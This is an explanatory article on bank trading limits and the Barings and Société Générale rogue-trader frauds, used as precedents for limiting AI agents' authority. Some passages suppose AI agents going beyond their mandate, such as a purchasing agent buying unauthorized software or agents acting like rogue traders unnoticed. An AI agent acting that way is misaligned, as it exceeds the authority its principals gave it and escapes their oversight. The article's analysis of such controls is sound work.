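# Trading limits and rogue traders as precedents for limiting the authority of AI agents

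## What is a trading limit, and when is a trade unauthorized?

A trading limit is a cap that a bank or other financial firm sets on what its traders may hold or lose. Traders use the firm's money and act in its name, and one trader can commit hundreds of millions of euros within minutes. The firm has to give traders enough freedom to do their job while limiting the damage if they prove wrong, careless or dishonest. A trade is unauthorized if it breaches the limits or is of a kind the firm doesn't allow. The press calls traders who hide such trades rogue traders, and a few of them have ruined or badly damaged their banks.

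Companies that use AI agents now have much the same problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on outside systems, with little human approval of each step. PYMNTS reports in *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* that businesses already let such agents initiate payments and approve refunds. Q McCallum, in an essay reissued by O'Reilly, coined the term "Rogue Operator Threat" for agents with broad reach and too little oversight, and compares them with rogue traders because the damage in both cases can grow unnoticed.

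### Positions, futures and margin

A position is what a trader or bank holds or owes in a market. A long position, such as owning a share, gains when the price rises. A short position gains when the price falls, because the trader has sold something for later delivery without yet owning it and can then buy it for less before the delivery date.

Much of the trading in this history used futures. A futures contract is an agreement, made on an exchange, to buy or sell something, such as oil, a government bond or a stock index, on a later date at a price fixed today. With an index, the two sides settle the difference in cash. Neither side pays the full price at the start. Instead, the exchange requires margin, a cash deposit that secures the position, and collects more from whichever side is losing. A trader with modest funds can therefore run up very large losses. If the margin is 10 percent,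 €50m in cash supports a position of €500m, and a 1 percent move against the trader costs €5m, a tenth of the deposit.

Traders often hold positions that offset one another. Hedging means taking a position that should gain when another loses. For example, a bank that owns €100m of German shares can sell futures on the German index and lose much of its exposure to a general fall. Arbitrage means buying something in one place and selling the same thing, or nearly the same, in another, to earn the gap between the two prices. If an index future trades at 100.00 on one exchange and 100.05 on another, a trader who buys €500m on the first and sells the same amount on the second earns about €250,000 once the prices meet, whether the index rises or falls in the meantime. Arbitrage therefore involves enormous positions with little expected risk and little profit per euro, so a bank that permits it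 gets used to seeing positions of that size.

### The mandate and the limits

A trader's mandate is the part of their authority that defines which products they may trade, in which markets, and for what purpose. Nick Leeson, whose hidden losses brought down the British bank Barings in 1995, had a mandate for arbitrage between exchanges in Singapore and Osaka but not for one-way bets, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

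A trading limit caps an amount. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, a 1998 section of a manual for bank examiners, describes the types of limit that banks use most.

- A gross limit caps the sum of all positions regardless of direction. A net limit caps what remains after long and short positions cancel. The manual advises banks to use both.
- A value-at-risk (VaR) limit caps an estimate: the loss that the portfolio should not exceed on, for example, 99 days in 100. The estimate usually rests on how prices have moved in the past.
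- A stop-loss limit caps the loss that a trader has already made over a day, a week or a month. When the loss reaches the cap, a senior manager has to step in and hedge the position or close it.
- A counterparty limit caps what the firm would lose if one particular trading partner failed to pay. For contracts that run for years, the bank counts the cost of replacing them at today's prices and adds an allowance for how much that cost may grow.

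Banks add special limits for options and for markets in which a seller may find no buyer. They keep so many limits because each one measures something the others leave out.

### A worked example

Suppose a desk buys €500m of futures on a stock index on one exchange and sells €480m of futures on the same index on another. Its gross exposure is 500 + 480 = €980m. Its net exposure is 500 − 480 = €20m long. If the index falls by 3 percent and both contracts follow it exactly, the desk loses €15m on the first exchange and gains €14.4m on the second. Its net loss is €0.6m, the same as on a single long position of €20m.

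In practice, the prices of the two contracts will not move exactly together. Traders call this basis risk, and the Federal Reserve's manual illustrates it with three American interest rates that all cover three months but still move differently. If the contract the desk bought falls by 3 percent and the contract it sold falls by only 2.5 percent, the gain on the second exchange shrinks to €12m. The desk then loses €3m, five times what it would lose on the same net exposure if both contracts fell by 3 percent.

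The VaR depends on whether the model allows the gap between the two contracts' prices to vary. This example assumes that the index has a daily standard deviation (a measure of its typical movement) of 1.2 percent, and that its changes follow the normal bell curve, on which one day in a hundred brings a loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations. A model that treats the two contracts as identical gives a VaR of 20 × 0.012 × 2.33, or about €0.56m. If the gap also varies, independently of the index, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percent a day, the €480m position adds a standard deviation of €0.96m to the €0.24m from the net position. The two combine to √(0.96² + 0.24²), or about €0.99m, which gives a VaR of €2.3m, about four times as high for the same trades. Both figures may still be too low, since the manual notes that some specialists believe extreme price moves are much more common than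 the bell curve implies.

With a set of illustrative caps, the desk's use of its limits looks like this:

| Limit and cap | What the two trades use | What the limit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gross, €1bn | €980m, or 98% | The offset: a one-way bet of €980m would use just as much |
| Net, €50m | €20m, or 40% | Drift between the two prices, and the cash that each exchange demands |
| One-day VaR, €1m | €0.56m or €2.3m, depending on the model | How bad the hundredth day can be |
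| Daily stop-loss, €2m | Nothing until the desk loses money | Losses still to come; a sudden €3m loss goes straight past the cap |
| Counterparty, €10m per partner | Little, since a clearing house stands behind each exchange's contracts | Losses from price moves |

Margin depends on the gross figure. At 10 percent, the desk has to deposit €50m with one exchange and €48m with the other. After the 3 percent fall, the first exchange requires another €15m, even though the second owes the desk nearly as much. A firm can therefore run short of cash on a position that is tiny when measured net. The counterparty limit would matter more if the desk had made the sale privately with another bank. After the fall, that bank would owe €14.4m, which is over the limit. If it failed, the desk would still have the €15m loss but lose the gain that was meant to cover it.

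Now suppose the €480m sale never took place and the trader only typed it into the bank's records. This is a fictitious trade, one that no real counterparty agreed to. The records still show a net exposure of €20m and a low VaR, but the bank actually holds a one-way position of €500m and loses €15m on a 3 percent fall. The false sale lowers the recorded net exposure and raises the recorded gross exposure, so of the two exposure limits, only the gross limit still constrains the trader.

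### Who sets a limit, and what should follow a breach

Senior management and the board of directors approve the limits for the whole bank, and managers divide them among business units, desks and traders. Under the Federal Reserve's manual, examiners judge the size of the limits against the bank's financial strength, because the bank should still be safe if every trader uses the full allowance at once. According to the manual, a very large limit lets a position grow without anyone senior hearing of it, and a very tight one is exceeded so often that people stop taking it seriously. In 2010, European supervisors expressly demanded limits for individual traders and built-in warnings of breaches, according to MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010).

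Control staff who are fully independent of the traders compare positions with limits. A trader who wants to exceed a limit should first get at least oral approval from a senior manager outside the trading area, and the bank should then keep a written record of the approval. If a desk repeatedly exceeds its limits, senior management has to deal with that as a problem in itself.

All this assumes that a trader can exceed a limit. According to the manual, "limits need not be absolute", and advisory limits can apply from, say, 75 percent of the full amount. The desk in the example would have passed that point at €750m. A soft limit only triggers a warning or is checked after the trade, while a system enforces a hard limit by refusing the order before it takes effect. A soft limit leaves room for judgment when closing a position quickly would cost more than keeping it, so its effect depends on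 whether anyone acts on the warning.

Exchanges and regulators also set caps, called position limits, on how much of a given contract any one participant may hold, to prevent anyone from cornering the market or manipulating its price. A bank's internal limit protects the bank, so a trader can hold many times what the bank allows while staying far below the exchange's limit, and the exchange would have no reason to object.

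### Errors, breaches and concealment

A breach is any excess over a limit or step outside a mandate, whatever the reason. It can happen without a trade. If a trader with a net limit of €50m holds a long position worth €49m, a 3 percent rise in the price takes the position to about €50.5m, which is over the limit. A typing error that turns an order for €5m into one for €50m may also cause a breach. Other errors cost money without causing a breach, for instance when a trader buys the contract for the wrong month but stays within the mandate and the limits. If a manager with the power to approve an excess does so in advance, the trade is authorized.

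A trader may also knowingly exceed a limit without hiding the position, and the trader's manager can then order a sale or raise the limit. But a trader who conceals the position alters the records that others use to calculate exposure and loss. The Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* (2003), a table from the Basel rules on bank capital, lists unauthorized activity under internal fraud. Its examples are deliberately unreported transactions, transactions of a forbidden type that lose money, and deliberately misvalued positions. The European Banking Authority kept the table's seven top-level types in the new version it published in August 2025, according to ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025).

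A table of losses leaves out unauthorized trades that made money, but supervisors of trading count those too. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, told its members that their controls should catch all unauthorized trading, profitable or not. FINRA's *Sound Practices for Preventing and Detecting Unauthorized Proprietary Trading* gives two reasons. Early warning signs often do not reveal whether the trader is winning or losing, and a firm that rewards a lucky breach encourages more breaches. This wider definition is more useful for thinking about limits, since the same order can make or lose a great deal of money depending on what the market does afterwards.

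### Front, middle and back office

Every limit depends on correct records, and every limit except a hard one also depends on somebody noticing the breach. Banks therefore split the work on each trade. The front office makes the trade, the middle office measures risk and results, and the back office confirms, settles and records the trade.

In the €480m sale, the trader agrees the price and enters the trade. The back office checks with the exchange that the sale exists, pays the margin, and carries out reconciliation (comparing the bank's records with those of an independent party). The middle office revalues the position at market prices it has obtained itself, calculates exposure and VaR, compares them with the limits, and reports the result to managers who do not trade. If the trader made up the sale, the exchange has no record of it, and the back office should discover this even if nobody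 suspects the trader.

The split follows the principle of segregation of duties, under which whoever takes an action must not also record, confirm or approve it. Leeson ran both the trading and the back office in Singapore, which let him alter the records of his own trades. To help keep the offices apart, FINRA advises firms to restrict each employee's computer access to only what the job requires, and to revoke back-office access when someone moves from there to a trading desk. It also advises them to limit what employees know about the monitoring, since someone who knows the checks can design a false trade that avoids them. In its manual, the Federal Reserve says risk managers should report to someone other than the head of trading, and tells examiners to check whether the risk managers' pay gives them a motive to overlook problems.

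### What the authority of an AI agent consists of

*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by FINRA executive Greg Ruppert, starts from the older sense of "agent", a person authorized to act on someone else's behalf. It describes AI agents as systems that plan, decide and act to reach a goal without predefined rules, and lists among their risks that they may go beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". Some AI agents already trade. *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues' (2026) review of 185 studies, describes a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores what happened before, reasons about what to do, places orders and adapts to the outcome. Older trading models mostly just predicted prices.

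What an AI agent can do depends on the accounts, credentials, budget and tools that someone has given it. Accounts are its identities on other systems, such as a login at a supplier or a brokerage, and credentials open those accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) lists the credentials that users of the AI assistant OpenClaw were exposing through badly configured installations, which were the keys and tokens that give a program access to a service and the signing keys that authenticate its messages and transactions. Anyone who copies these can act in the agent's place, so the authority lies in the credentials as much as in the agent. The budget is the money or computing time that the agent may spend, and the tools are the functions that it can call, for example to send an e-mail, run code or place an order.

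These things determine what an agent can do. Its mandate is what it is allowed to do, which is usually narrower and often exists only as a written instruction. A purchasing agent with a company card and a €5,000 budget may have orders to buy office supplies. If it buys a €900 software subscription, the payment goes through and stays within budget, but the agent has breached its mandate. Leeson's access likewise let him place trading orders that his mandate forbade. Banks address this gap for agents in much the way FINRA asked them to for staff. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase lists defined identity, delegated authority and "least-privilege access" (only the permissions that the task needs) for each agent, along with points at which the agent has to pass a risky action to someone else.

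Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, report on four agents that their company, Hygentra, runs in cryptocurrency markets, mostly in simulation. Each agent has a mandate, such as following trends or betting on reversals, and a cap of five open positions. The model picks the asset, the direction and the price at which to abandon the trade, and a separate program carries out the trades. The agents stayed within the cap in 23 of 24 runs, but for almost two weeks in August a configuration setting switched off the program's automatic exits. Hygentra is reporting on its own product, though the disabled exits are an unflattering detail, and they show that an agent's real limits include whatever settings people can change around it.

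Open positions are easy to count, so a trading program can be limited to, say, five. As meelod observes in *Useful Is Not Governable*, a position limit has a clear meaning for a trading program, but the equivalent for an AI agent depends on the setting and may cover the messages it sends, its calls to other programs, the money it spends or the sensitive data it opens.

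## How did one trader's hidden account bring down Barings?

Administrators took control of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, on 26 February 1995. Nick Leeson, the general manager and head trader of its subsidiary Barings Futures Singapore, had hidden losses on trades that the bank had never allowed him to make. By the next day those losses came to £827m.

Two official inquiries reconstructed what Leeson had done. In Britain, the Board of Banking Supervision, chaired by the Governor of the Bank of England, published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) in July. Singapore's Finance Ministry appointed two accountants, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, whose report followed in October. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House of Commons that the Board could not determine Leeson's motives or whether he had acted alone, because he had declined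 to cooperate and legal obstacles had kept it from seeing some Singapore documents (Hansard, 1995).

### What Barings allowed Leeson to do

At first, Leeson's job was only to carry out orders from other Barings offices and clients. From 1993, according to Zawya (2006), Barings also let him trade for the firm, within limits that applied during the trading day. He was supposed to profit from price gaps between the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX) and the Japanese exchanges. He mainly traded futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, and on Japanese government bonds. The Nikkei contract in Singapore was half the size of the one in Osaka, so if he bought 1,000 contracts in Osaka, he had to sell 2,000 in Singapore to match them. He had no permission to sell options.

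Barings called this arbitrage "switching" and regarded it as almost free of risk. *Doubling*, Brown and Steenbeek's study of Leeson's trading, describes how Barings could quote a client the Osaka price, buy the futures more cheaply in Singapore and keep the difference. Few firms had the customers and memberships to do this on both exchanges, so headquarters believed that Barings had found a niche and that this explained such large profits.

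### How account 88888 worked

Leeson opened account 88888 on 3 July 1992, two days after the subsidiary began trading on SIMEX. His firm's system listed it as an error account, which holds mistaken trades until someone corrects them. A firm should close any position left in such an account the same day. But SIMEX's system listed 88888 as a client account belonging to Barings in London.

About five days after opening the account, Leeson had a systems consultant remove it from the daily reports that Singapore sent to London. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that reproduces figures from the Board's report, notes that the account still appeared in the file on margin payments. Lim and Tan found that margin details for all of the Singapore trades reached Baring Securities, the group's securities company, every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore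 report*. London therefore had data on the account throughout, but nobody analysed it.

Leeson put his unauthorized trades in account 88888 and also used it to make the authorized business look profitable, mainly through cross trades, in which one member of an exchange is both buyer and seller. SIMEX permitted these if the member first called out the price three times and no one else took it. On 20 January 1995, account 88888 bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts from the account for authorized arbitrage at an index level of 18,950. Leeson's settlement staff then split the trade into several smaller ones at invented prices, which averaged 19,019. Each point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the 69-point difference gave the arbitrage account a false profit of about ¥240m and account 88888 a matching loss. Five such trades in a week moved ¥2.2bn this way. Barings was on both sides of each trade, so its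 exposure to the market did not change.

Leeson hid the open positions with similar methods. Shortly before the market closed, he moved unmatched positions out of the accounts that other Barings offices could see and into account 88888. Sometimes he had staff record fictitious trades at the end of the day and reverse them the next morning, which reduced the position that SIMEX saw and the margin it demanded.

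Leeson also had to make the account's balance look harmless whenever someone might check it. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a High Court judgment, describes how he brought it to zero. At the end of September 1992, he credited the account with a payment from London that arrived only on 1 October. In most months from February 1993, he had false entries made at the end of the month and reversed a day later.

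Reconciliation should have exposed each of these tricks, but Leeson supervised the people who did it and signed off on the results himself. According to The Independent, his staff also had standing instructions to shred one copy of the statements for account 88888 and give him the other.

The High Court judge took a milder view of Leeson's double role. The Singapore subsidiary had sued its auditors, Deloitte & Touche, for missing the fraud in their audits for 1992 and 1993. The judge held that small brokers in Singapore commonly put one person in charge of both offices, and that this raised the risk of unauthorized trading only slightly. He still found the auditors negligent, because they accepted the late payment as a September one and failed to investigate a gap in the 1993 accounts. The subsidiary had to collect more margin from customers than it deposited with SIMEX, but its balance sheet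 showed more deposited than collected, which meant that some positions at SIMEX did not belong to customers.

The ruling on the double role concerns what an auditor should have suspected in advance. The concealment still relied on that double role, because an independent settlement manager would have had no reason to alter the prices.

### From £23m to £927m

The Board's figures, as *Not Just One Man* reproduces them, show how far Leeson's reported results were from the real ones:

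| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result | Total hidden loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8m | £21m loss | £23m |
| 1994 | £28.5m | £185m loss | £208m |
| 1995, to 27 February | £18.6m | £619m loss | £827m |

Closing the positions brought the total loss to £927m. The draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102m for the whole group, after setting aside the same amount for bonuses. The group's recorded capital was about £350m, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, which thinks Barings might have survived if someone had discovered the losses at the end of 1994. Eisenhammer (1995), in *Barings was warned twice about disaster two warnings of disaster*, cites evidence given to the investigators that the bank was already technically bankrupt by then. The published totals do not support this, since subtracting the losses at that date from the group's capital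 leaves about £140m.

The way Leeson covered his losses made the later ones much worse. He sold options on the Nikkei index and credited the premiums, the fees buyers paid at the start, to account 88888, where they offset its losses and helped to pay the margin. In exchange, Barings had to buy or sell the index at a fixed price if the buyers chose. Leeson mostly sold options to buy and options to sell together, so the bank kept the premiums if the index stayed close to its level at the time but could lose without limit if it moved far. By the end he had sold 70,892 options, most of which depended on the index staying between roughly 18,500 and 20,000.

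An earthquake hit Kobe on 17 January 1995, and on 23 January the Nikkei fell by about 1,000 points to below 18,000. Leeson kept buying futures as prices fell. On 20 January he bought 10,814 contracts for delivery in March, and by 22 February account 88888 held more than 55,000 of them. He was also betting that Japanese government bonds would fall. In early February a recovery briefly erased all his losses since the start of the year, but in the last two weeks of the month all his markets moved against him.

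Barings' managers in London believed Leeson held about 30,000 Nikkei contracts, all matched by offsetting positions. He held about 61,000, all unhedged. They were worth $7bn and made up almost half of all the March contracts outstanding. The Osaka exchange published his position there every week, so outsiders could see it was huge. But anyone who knew of the arbitrage business would have assumed he had sold the same amount in Singapore.

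Lim and Tan calculated that by the end of January the losses had reached only a quarter of their final size. The Reserve Bank of Australia reports that Barings made a quarter of its gross losses on a single day. Gross losses ignore gains elsewhere, so they were at least as large as the net loss of £827m, and that day's loss was at least £200m, more than half the group's capital. The Reserve Bank concluded that supervisors can't rely on statistical returns for early warning of such losses and should instead examine how a bank measures and controls its risk.

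### What Barings did about the warnings

Leeson's profits were the first warning, because arbitrage earns little on each trade and competitors can copy it. In 1994 the group that included his business earned five times what it had planned. At one point, managers acknowledged that his arbitrage brought in over 60 percent of the revenue from the bank's derivatives business worldwide. Senior managers didn't ask why larger rivals weren't doing the same. They thought most of the profit came from Nikkei futures, although the reported profit from government bonds was about five times as large. They proposed a $720,000 bonus for him.

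The payments to Singapore were harder to explain away. Real arbitrage ties up cash on two exchanges, but a matched business should not need more and more money from head office. Leeson first covered his losses with customers' surplus margin, but by early 1994 that was no longer enough, and he began asking London for dollars without linking them to any particular client. He told London that SIMEX was demanding margin in advance, during the trading day, and that clients in other time zones couldn't pay quickly enough.

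Barings sent the money anyway, £742m in total, and just before the collapse this funding was about twice the group's capital. The London office seems to have thought it was lending to clients, though by then the loans apparently came to more than £300m against about £31m of collateral. The bank's credit committee never formally reviewed these loans. The Board, as quoted by The Independent, wrote that failing to investigate the transfers "played a major part in the collapse". The High Court judge ruled that by the end of April 1994 the auditors' mistakes were no longer an effective cause of the losses, because Barings was itself funding the fraud and should have found it.

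Internal auditors who visited Singapore in August 1994 called Leeson's control of both the trading and settlement offices "an excessive concentration of powers". They wanted him to stop supervising the settlement staff, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with SIMEX and with the bank. Simon Jones, the chief operating officer in Singapore, told them that Leeson would stop at once, but Leeson kept doing all four. The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the back office, and management replied that there wasn't enough work for a full-time risk manager.

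SIMEX came close to exposing the account. On 5 January 1995 it asked about a $100m discrepancy in the margin for 88888. On 11 January a senior SIMEX official wrote to Jones, a senior Barings manager, that Leeson's absence did not excuse the lack of an adequate explanation. The official also wrote that Barings appeared to be financing the account's positions itself, which SIMEX's rules forbade for a customer's account. The letter gave Jones the number of the secret account about six weeks before Leeson fled. The National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings* reports that Barings assured SIMEX it had enough money to support its trading. Lim and Tan thought SIMEX negligent for accepting such assurances.

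Later that month the external auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, found that about $75m was missing from the Singapore accounts. An American firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, appeared to owe the money, and Leeson supported this claim with a doctored payment statement. In February, senior managers told the bank's risk and management committees that this was an "operational error". The group treasurer went to Singapore on 4 February to look into the concerns of the auditors and SIMEX, but Leeson stayed at his post until 23 February. The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* reports that the bank's asset and liability committee in London told Leeson to reduce his positions but did nothing to make sure he obeyed.

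The two inquiries disagreed about the cause of this inaction. The Board blamed a failure of controls and confusion among managers. Lim and Tan accused Peter Norris, the chief executive of the investment bank, and James Bax, the regional manager, of playing down the missing $75m and discouraging an independent investigation. Both men denied it, but the inspectors said they could not accept the denials, partly because Barings found account 88888 within hours of Leeson's disappearance. That shows managers could easily have found the account, but not that they already knew about it. The accusation of a cover-up rests more on witnesses who confirmed that Norris had a long meeting with Leeson in February, which Norris had denied.

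### The Board's lessons and its critics

The Board concluded that the business in Singapore wasn't especially complex and that people at Barings had not done their jobs properly. It drew five lessons for managers:

1. Management teams must fully understand the businesses they manage.
2. Management must make clear who is responsible for each business and tell everyone concerned.
3. Every effective control system needs a clear segregation of duties.
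4. Every business needs its own controls, including independent risk management.
5. Top management and the audit committee must see that the bank quickly fixes significant weaknesses once auditors or others have identified them.

Barings had the clearest chance to follow the fifth lesson, since its own auditors had identified the central weakness six months before the collapse. None of the five lessons is to set a tighter limit. Leeson's mandate already forbade one-way bets and the sale of options, and managers who took his reports at face value saw no breach.

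Critics in Parliament thought the recommendations lacked substance. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1995), the Viscount of Falkland compared some of them to a car manual that tells the owner to put the key in the ignition. Lord Eatwell argued that the collapse also required "a rogue management and a rogue regulatory system", and that only the regulatory system was still in place. He wanted an independent review of whether the Bank of England should continue to supervise banks. The Independent's *Barings report avoids central issue* pointed out that the Bank of England was formally responsible for Barings worldwide, while the Securities and Futures Authority, which understood the securities business, looked only at the group's British operations.

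The sharpest complaint was that the Board had a conflict of interest. *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’*, an academic article, argues that a panel chaired by the Bank's own Governor refused to criticise the Bank and instead blamed one of its senior managers. That is too strong, because the Board's independent members, whom Clarke had asked to review the Bank's role separately with outside advisers, did find faults. In 1993 the Bank had informally excused Barings from the rule that a bank must give notice before taking on an exposure above 25 percent of its capital, and it then took almost two years to reimpose the limit. It had also shown a "lack of rigour" in agreeing to supervise Barings' bank and securities company as one, which in practice weakened control over the money going to Singapore. Still, the Board did not hold the Bank responsible for the collapse,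 and it could not determine whether the delay over the 25 percent limit had contributed.

The government accepted the Board's view that British regulation needed better execution rather than a new structure. Kuprianov (1995), in *Derivatives Debacles*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, also saw no case for sweeping reform, but he saw a need for closer cooperation between regulators in different countries. The two inquiries did not cooperate closely either. Lim and Tan accused the Bank of England of obstructing their work and of ignoring its own limits on Barings' exposure, but their report did not mention the role of Singapore's central bank.

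## How did a Société Générale trader hold €49 billion behind a €125 million limit?

Leeson could hide his losses because he ran his own back office. Jérôme Kerviel, who traded share derivatives at the French bank Société Générale, did not run his own. The bank had separate middle and back offices, a risk department and regular checks on positions. Even so, between 2 and 18 January 2008 he built up a long position of €49bn in stock index futures, and checks against his desk's limit showed nothing unusual. Closing the position cost the bank €6.4bn.

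The fullest account is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report the bank's inspection department completed on 20 May. The inspectors worked from the trading records, so their counts of false entries are fairly reliable. But they were judging their own employer and could not question everyone involved, so their views on who was to blame call for more caution. France's banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, carried out its own inspection and criticised the bank's controls more harshly. In July 2008 it reprimanded the bank and fined it €4m, giving its reasons in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008).

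### What the €125m limit covered

Kerviel knew how the bank checked its trades because he had spent five years in the middle office before becoming a trader, according to Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008). His desk sold turbo warrants, which let clients bet on a share or an index with mostly borrowed money and which end early if the price crosses a set barrier. The desk hedged the warrants by trading the shares or the index itself. From July 2007 Kerviel also did arbitrage, buying mispriced turbos from other banks and selling futures against them.

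Both activities should leave almost no exposure to the direction of the market. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), traders could bet on a rise or a fall only with small leftover positions, briefly and within strict limits. The bank capped the whole desk's net position at €125m. The desk manager checked that position, and the inspectors found no fault with how he did it.

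The trouble was that the net figure came from the front office's own records, and Kerviel could add trades to them. Suppose, to keep the example simple, that the desk held nothing except his €49bn of futures. To bring the recorded net position down to €125m, he needed fictitious sales of at least €48.875bn, or 99.7 percent of the real position. With sales of exactly €49bn, the figures would have been:

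| | Real position | Position in the bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| Long | €49bn | €49bn |
| Short | 0 | €49bn |
| Net | €49bn | 0 |
| Gross | €49bn | €98bn |
| Result if the market falls by 1 percent | €490m loss | 0 |

Kerviel's real net position was 392 times the limit, but his recorded net position was zero because false trades offset the real ones. A gross measure would have counted both, for a total of €98 billion, and more false trades would only have raised it. To lower it, he would have had to remove the real purchases from the records, and the clearing house was collecting margin on those every day.

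The bank had no gross limit for the desk, and no limit on positions that traders opened and closed within the day. It told the regulator, the Commission bancaire, that net limits were a suitable way to monitor market risk. The Commission accepted that they might be, but objected that net figures alone don't reveal very large transactions, which commit the bank and can go wrong for reasons other than price moves. The French Ministry of the Economy's *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008) likewise suggested that investigators check whether the bank had monitored the nominal amounts (the full face value) of each trader's contracts.

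A gross cap of, for example, €10bn would have left this desk a lot of room, and Kerviel's real and fictitious trades together would have passed it by the end of March 2007. The desk's arbitrage in competitors' turbos involved €916m of futures in the whole second half of 2007, with hedges for clients on top. These figures don't support the usual argument against gross limits, which is that arbitrage needs large positions, so a cap would either get in the way or be too loose to matter. The bank was moving towards such a check, and by January 2008 it had drafted, but not circulated, a new version of its trading manual that required desk managers to check net and gross positions every day.

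### Three kinds of false entry

Kerviel had to hide the money he made as well as the position. A desk with a net position of €125m cannot plausibly earn hundreds of millions in a few weeks, so a large profit would have given him away as surely as a large loss. The inspectors found that he used three kinds of false entry:

- Fictitious trades in the opposite direction to the real position brought both the recorded position and its unrealized gains or losses close to zero. The inspectors counted 947 of these. Almost two-thirds were futures without a named counterparty. In 358 cases the field was blank, and in 262 it contained only the word "pending". The inspectors allow that a few of the blanks may have been honest mistakes.
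- Fictitious purchases and sales of the same quantity at different prices left the position unchanged but created a false loss or gain, which hid the results of positions he had already closed. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the company SolarWorld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53, for a false loss of €22.7m. The inspectors counted 115 trades of this kind.
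- False provisions changed the value of his positions directly. A provision in this sense is a correction that a trading assistant enters when the bank's model misprices something, and it usually comes to a few hundred thousand euros at most. The inspectors found at least nine false ones. The largest, on 10 January 2008, took almost €1.5bn off his recorded profit.

Asking the supposed counterparties would have exposed most of these entries, so Kerviel chose types of trade that nobody would ask about for a while. Banks customarily confirm a trade with a deferred start date only a few days before that date. Société Générale didn't seek confirmation for trades with its subsidiary ClickOptions, and compared the two companies' books only once a month. Trades with a "pending" counterparty stayed in the front office system, which supplied the risk figures, and never reached the back office. Staff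 checked provisions only at the end of the month, and the Commission bancaire found that the bank had dropped a daily check in 2006, after it automated the monthly one.

Kerviel cancelled each false entry before a check was due and replaced it with another. He also varied the types of false entry so that he would less often have to explain himself to the same person. At the time, nobody at the bank monitored cancelled or altered trades, trades with deferred start dates or placeholder counterparties, positions with a high nominal value, or corrections that were entered and removed within a month. The inspectors thought that checks on these would probably have exposed him.

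Kerviel did not need colleagues' access codes to cancel trades, because traders on his desk had wide rights to create, change and delete trades in the system. A project to remove those rights was not due to reach the desk until 2008. In January 2008 the bank said he had also misused colleagues' codes, but by 20 February the inspectors had concluded that the seven suspected incidents rested on a misreading of the data. When staff wanted proof of a trade, Kerviel sent them forged e-mails, and the inspectors found seven of these.

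### From €15m to €49bn

Kerviel's hidden positions were small for about a year and a half and then grew very quickly:

| Date | Hidden position |
|---|---|
| June 2005 to February 2006 | Up to €15m, in shares |
| Rest of 2006 | Up to €135m, mainly in shares |
| 24 January 2007 | About €850m short in index futures |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6bn short |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6bn short |
| 30 June 2007 | €28bn short |
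| 31 October 2007 | €30bn short, after he had closed the first position in August |
| 31 December 2007 | No index position |
| 18 January 2008 | €49bn long |

The growth in early 2007 coincided with a gap in supervision. Kerviel's manager resigned in January and left on the 26th, and the bank didn't appoint a successor until April. In the meantime, the desk's most senior trader signed off most of its monthly results without really checking them, and in March Kerviel signed off the results of his own main trading book. The new manager had no trading experience. He checked the net position but not the database of all the day's trades, which the inspectors thought would have revealed the fraud.

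By the end of 2007 Kerviel had closed that year's short positions at a profit of about €1.5bn. The clearing house had paid this money to the bank, but his false entries kept it out of his results. In January 2008 he bet that markets would rise, and they fell. Asian markets dropped sharply in the night before the bank began to close the position on 21 January, and by the time it finished on 23 January it had lost €6.4bn. The hidden €1.5bn profit also belonged to the bank, so the fraud's net cost was €4.9bn.

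The loss was about 13 percent of the €49 billion. Société Générale kept its sales to about 8 percent of daily volume in each market. The French Ministry of the Economy concluded that the sales had not caused that week's market falls, but it relied on information from the bank and its supervisors that it had not independently tested.

### The signals and the responses

Kerviel's managers had for years tolerated one kind of unauthorized bet, in which he opened and closed a position within the day. The traders called this "spiel" (German for "game"), and Kerviel and his first manager exchanged e-mails about it from November 2004. The bets were unrelated to his work on turbos, and the inspectors found no formal record of any cap on them. In July 2005 the manager noticed that Kerviel had kept an unhedged position of about €10m in shares of the insurer Allianz overnight. The manager reprimanded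 him informally but did not discover the false trades that Kerviel was starting to use to hide such positions.

The inspectors thought this tolerance let Kerviel operate more freely. They also concluded that his superiors never knew the size of the hidden positions or how he concealed them, although Kerviel has maintained that they knew. The inspectors could not ask his first manager, who had left the bank.

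Once the positions had become enormous, there were many more signals:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| In April and May 2007 the middle office reported anomalies in Kerviel's accounts that his explanations did not resolve | The two managers above his desk manager did not react |
| In July 2007 his main trading book borrowed €500m in cash twice | The head of Delta One, the unit that included his desk, asked only whether he needed to renew the loans |
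| In October 2007 the desk went €10m over its €125m limit | The desk manager did not look into the cause |
| In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex sent two letters about his trading | Compliance staff passed his explanations to the desk manager, who did not follow them up |
| For 2007 he reported earnings of €43m, six times as much as in 2006 | No manager examined how he had made the money |
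| At the end of 2007 brokerage fees for his main book came to €6.2m, or 28 percent of its annual earnings | Three levels of management did not analyse them |
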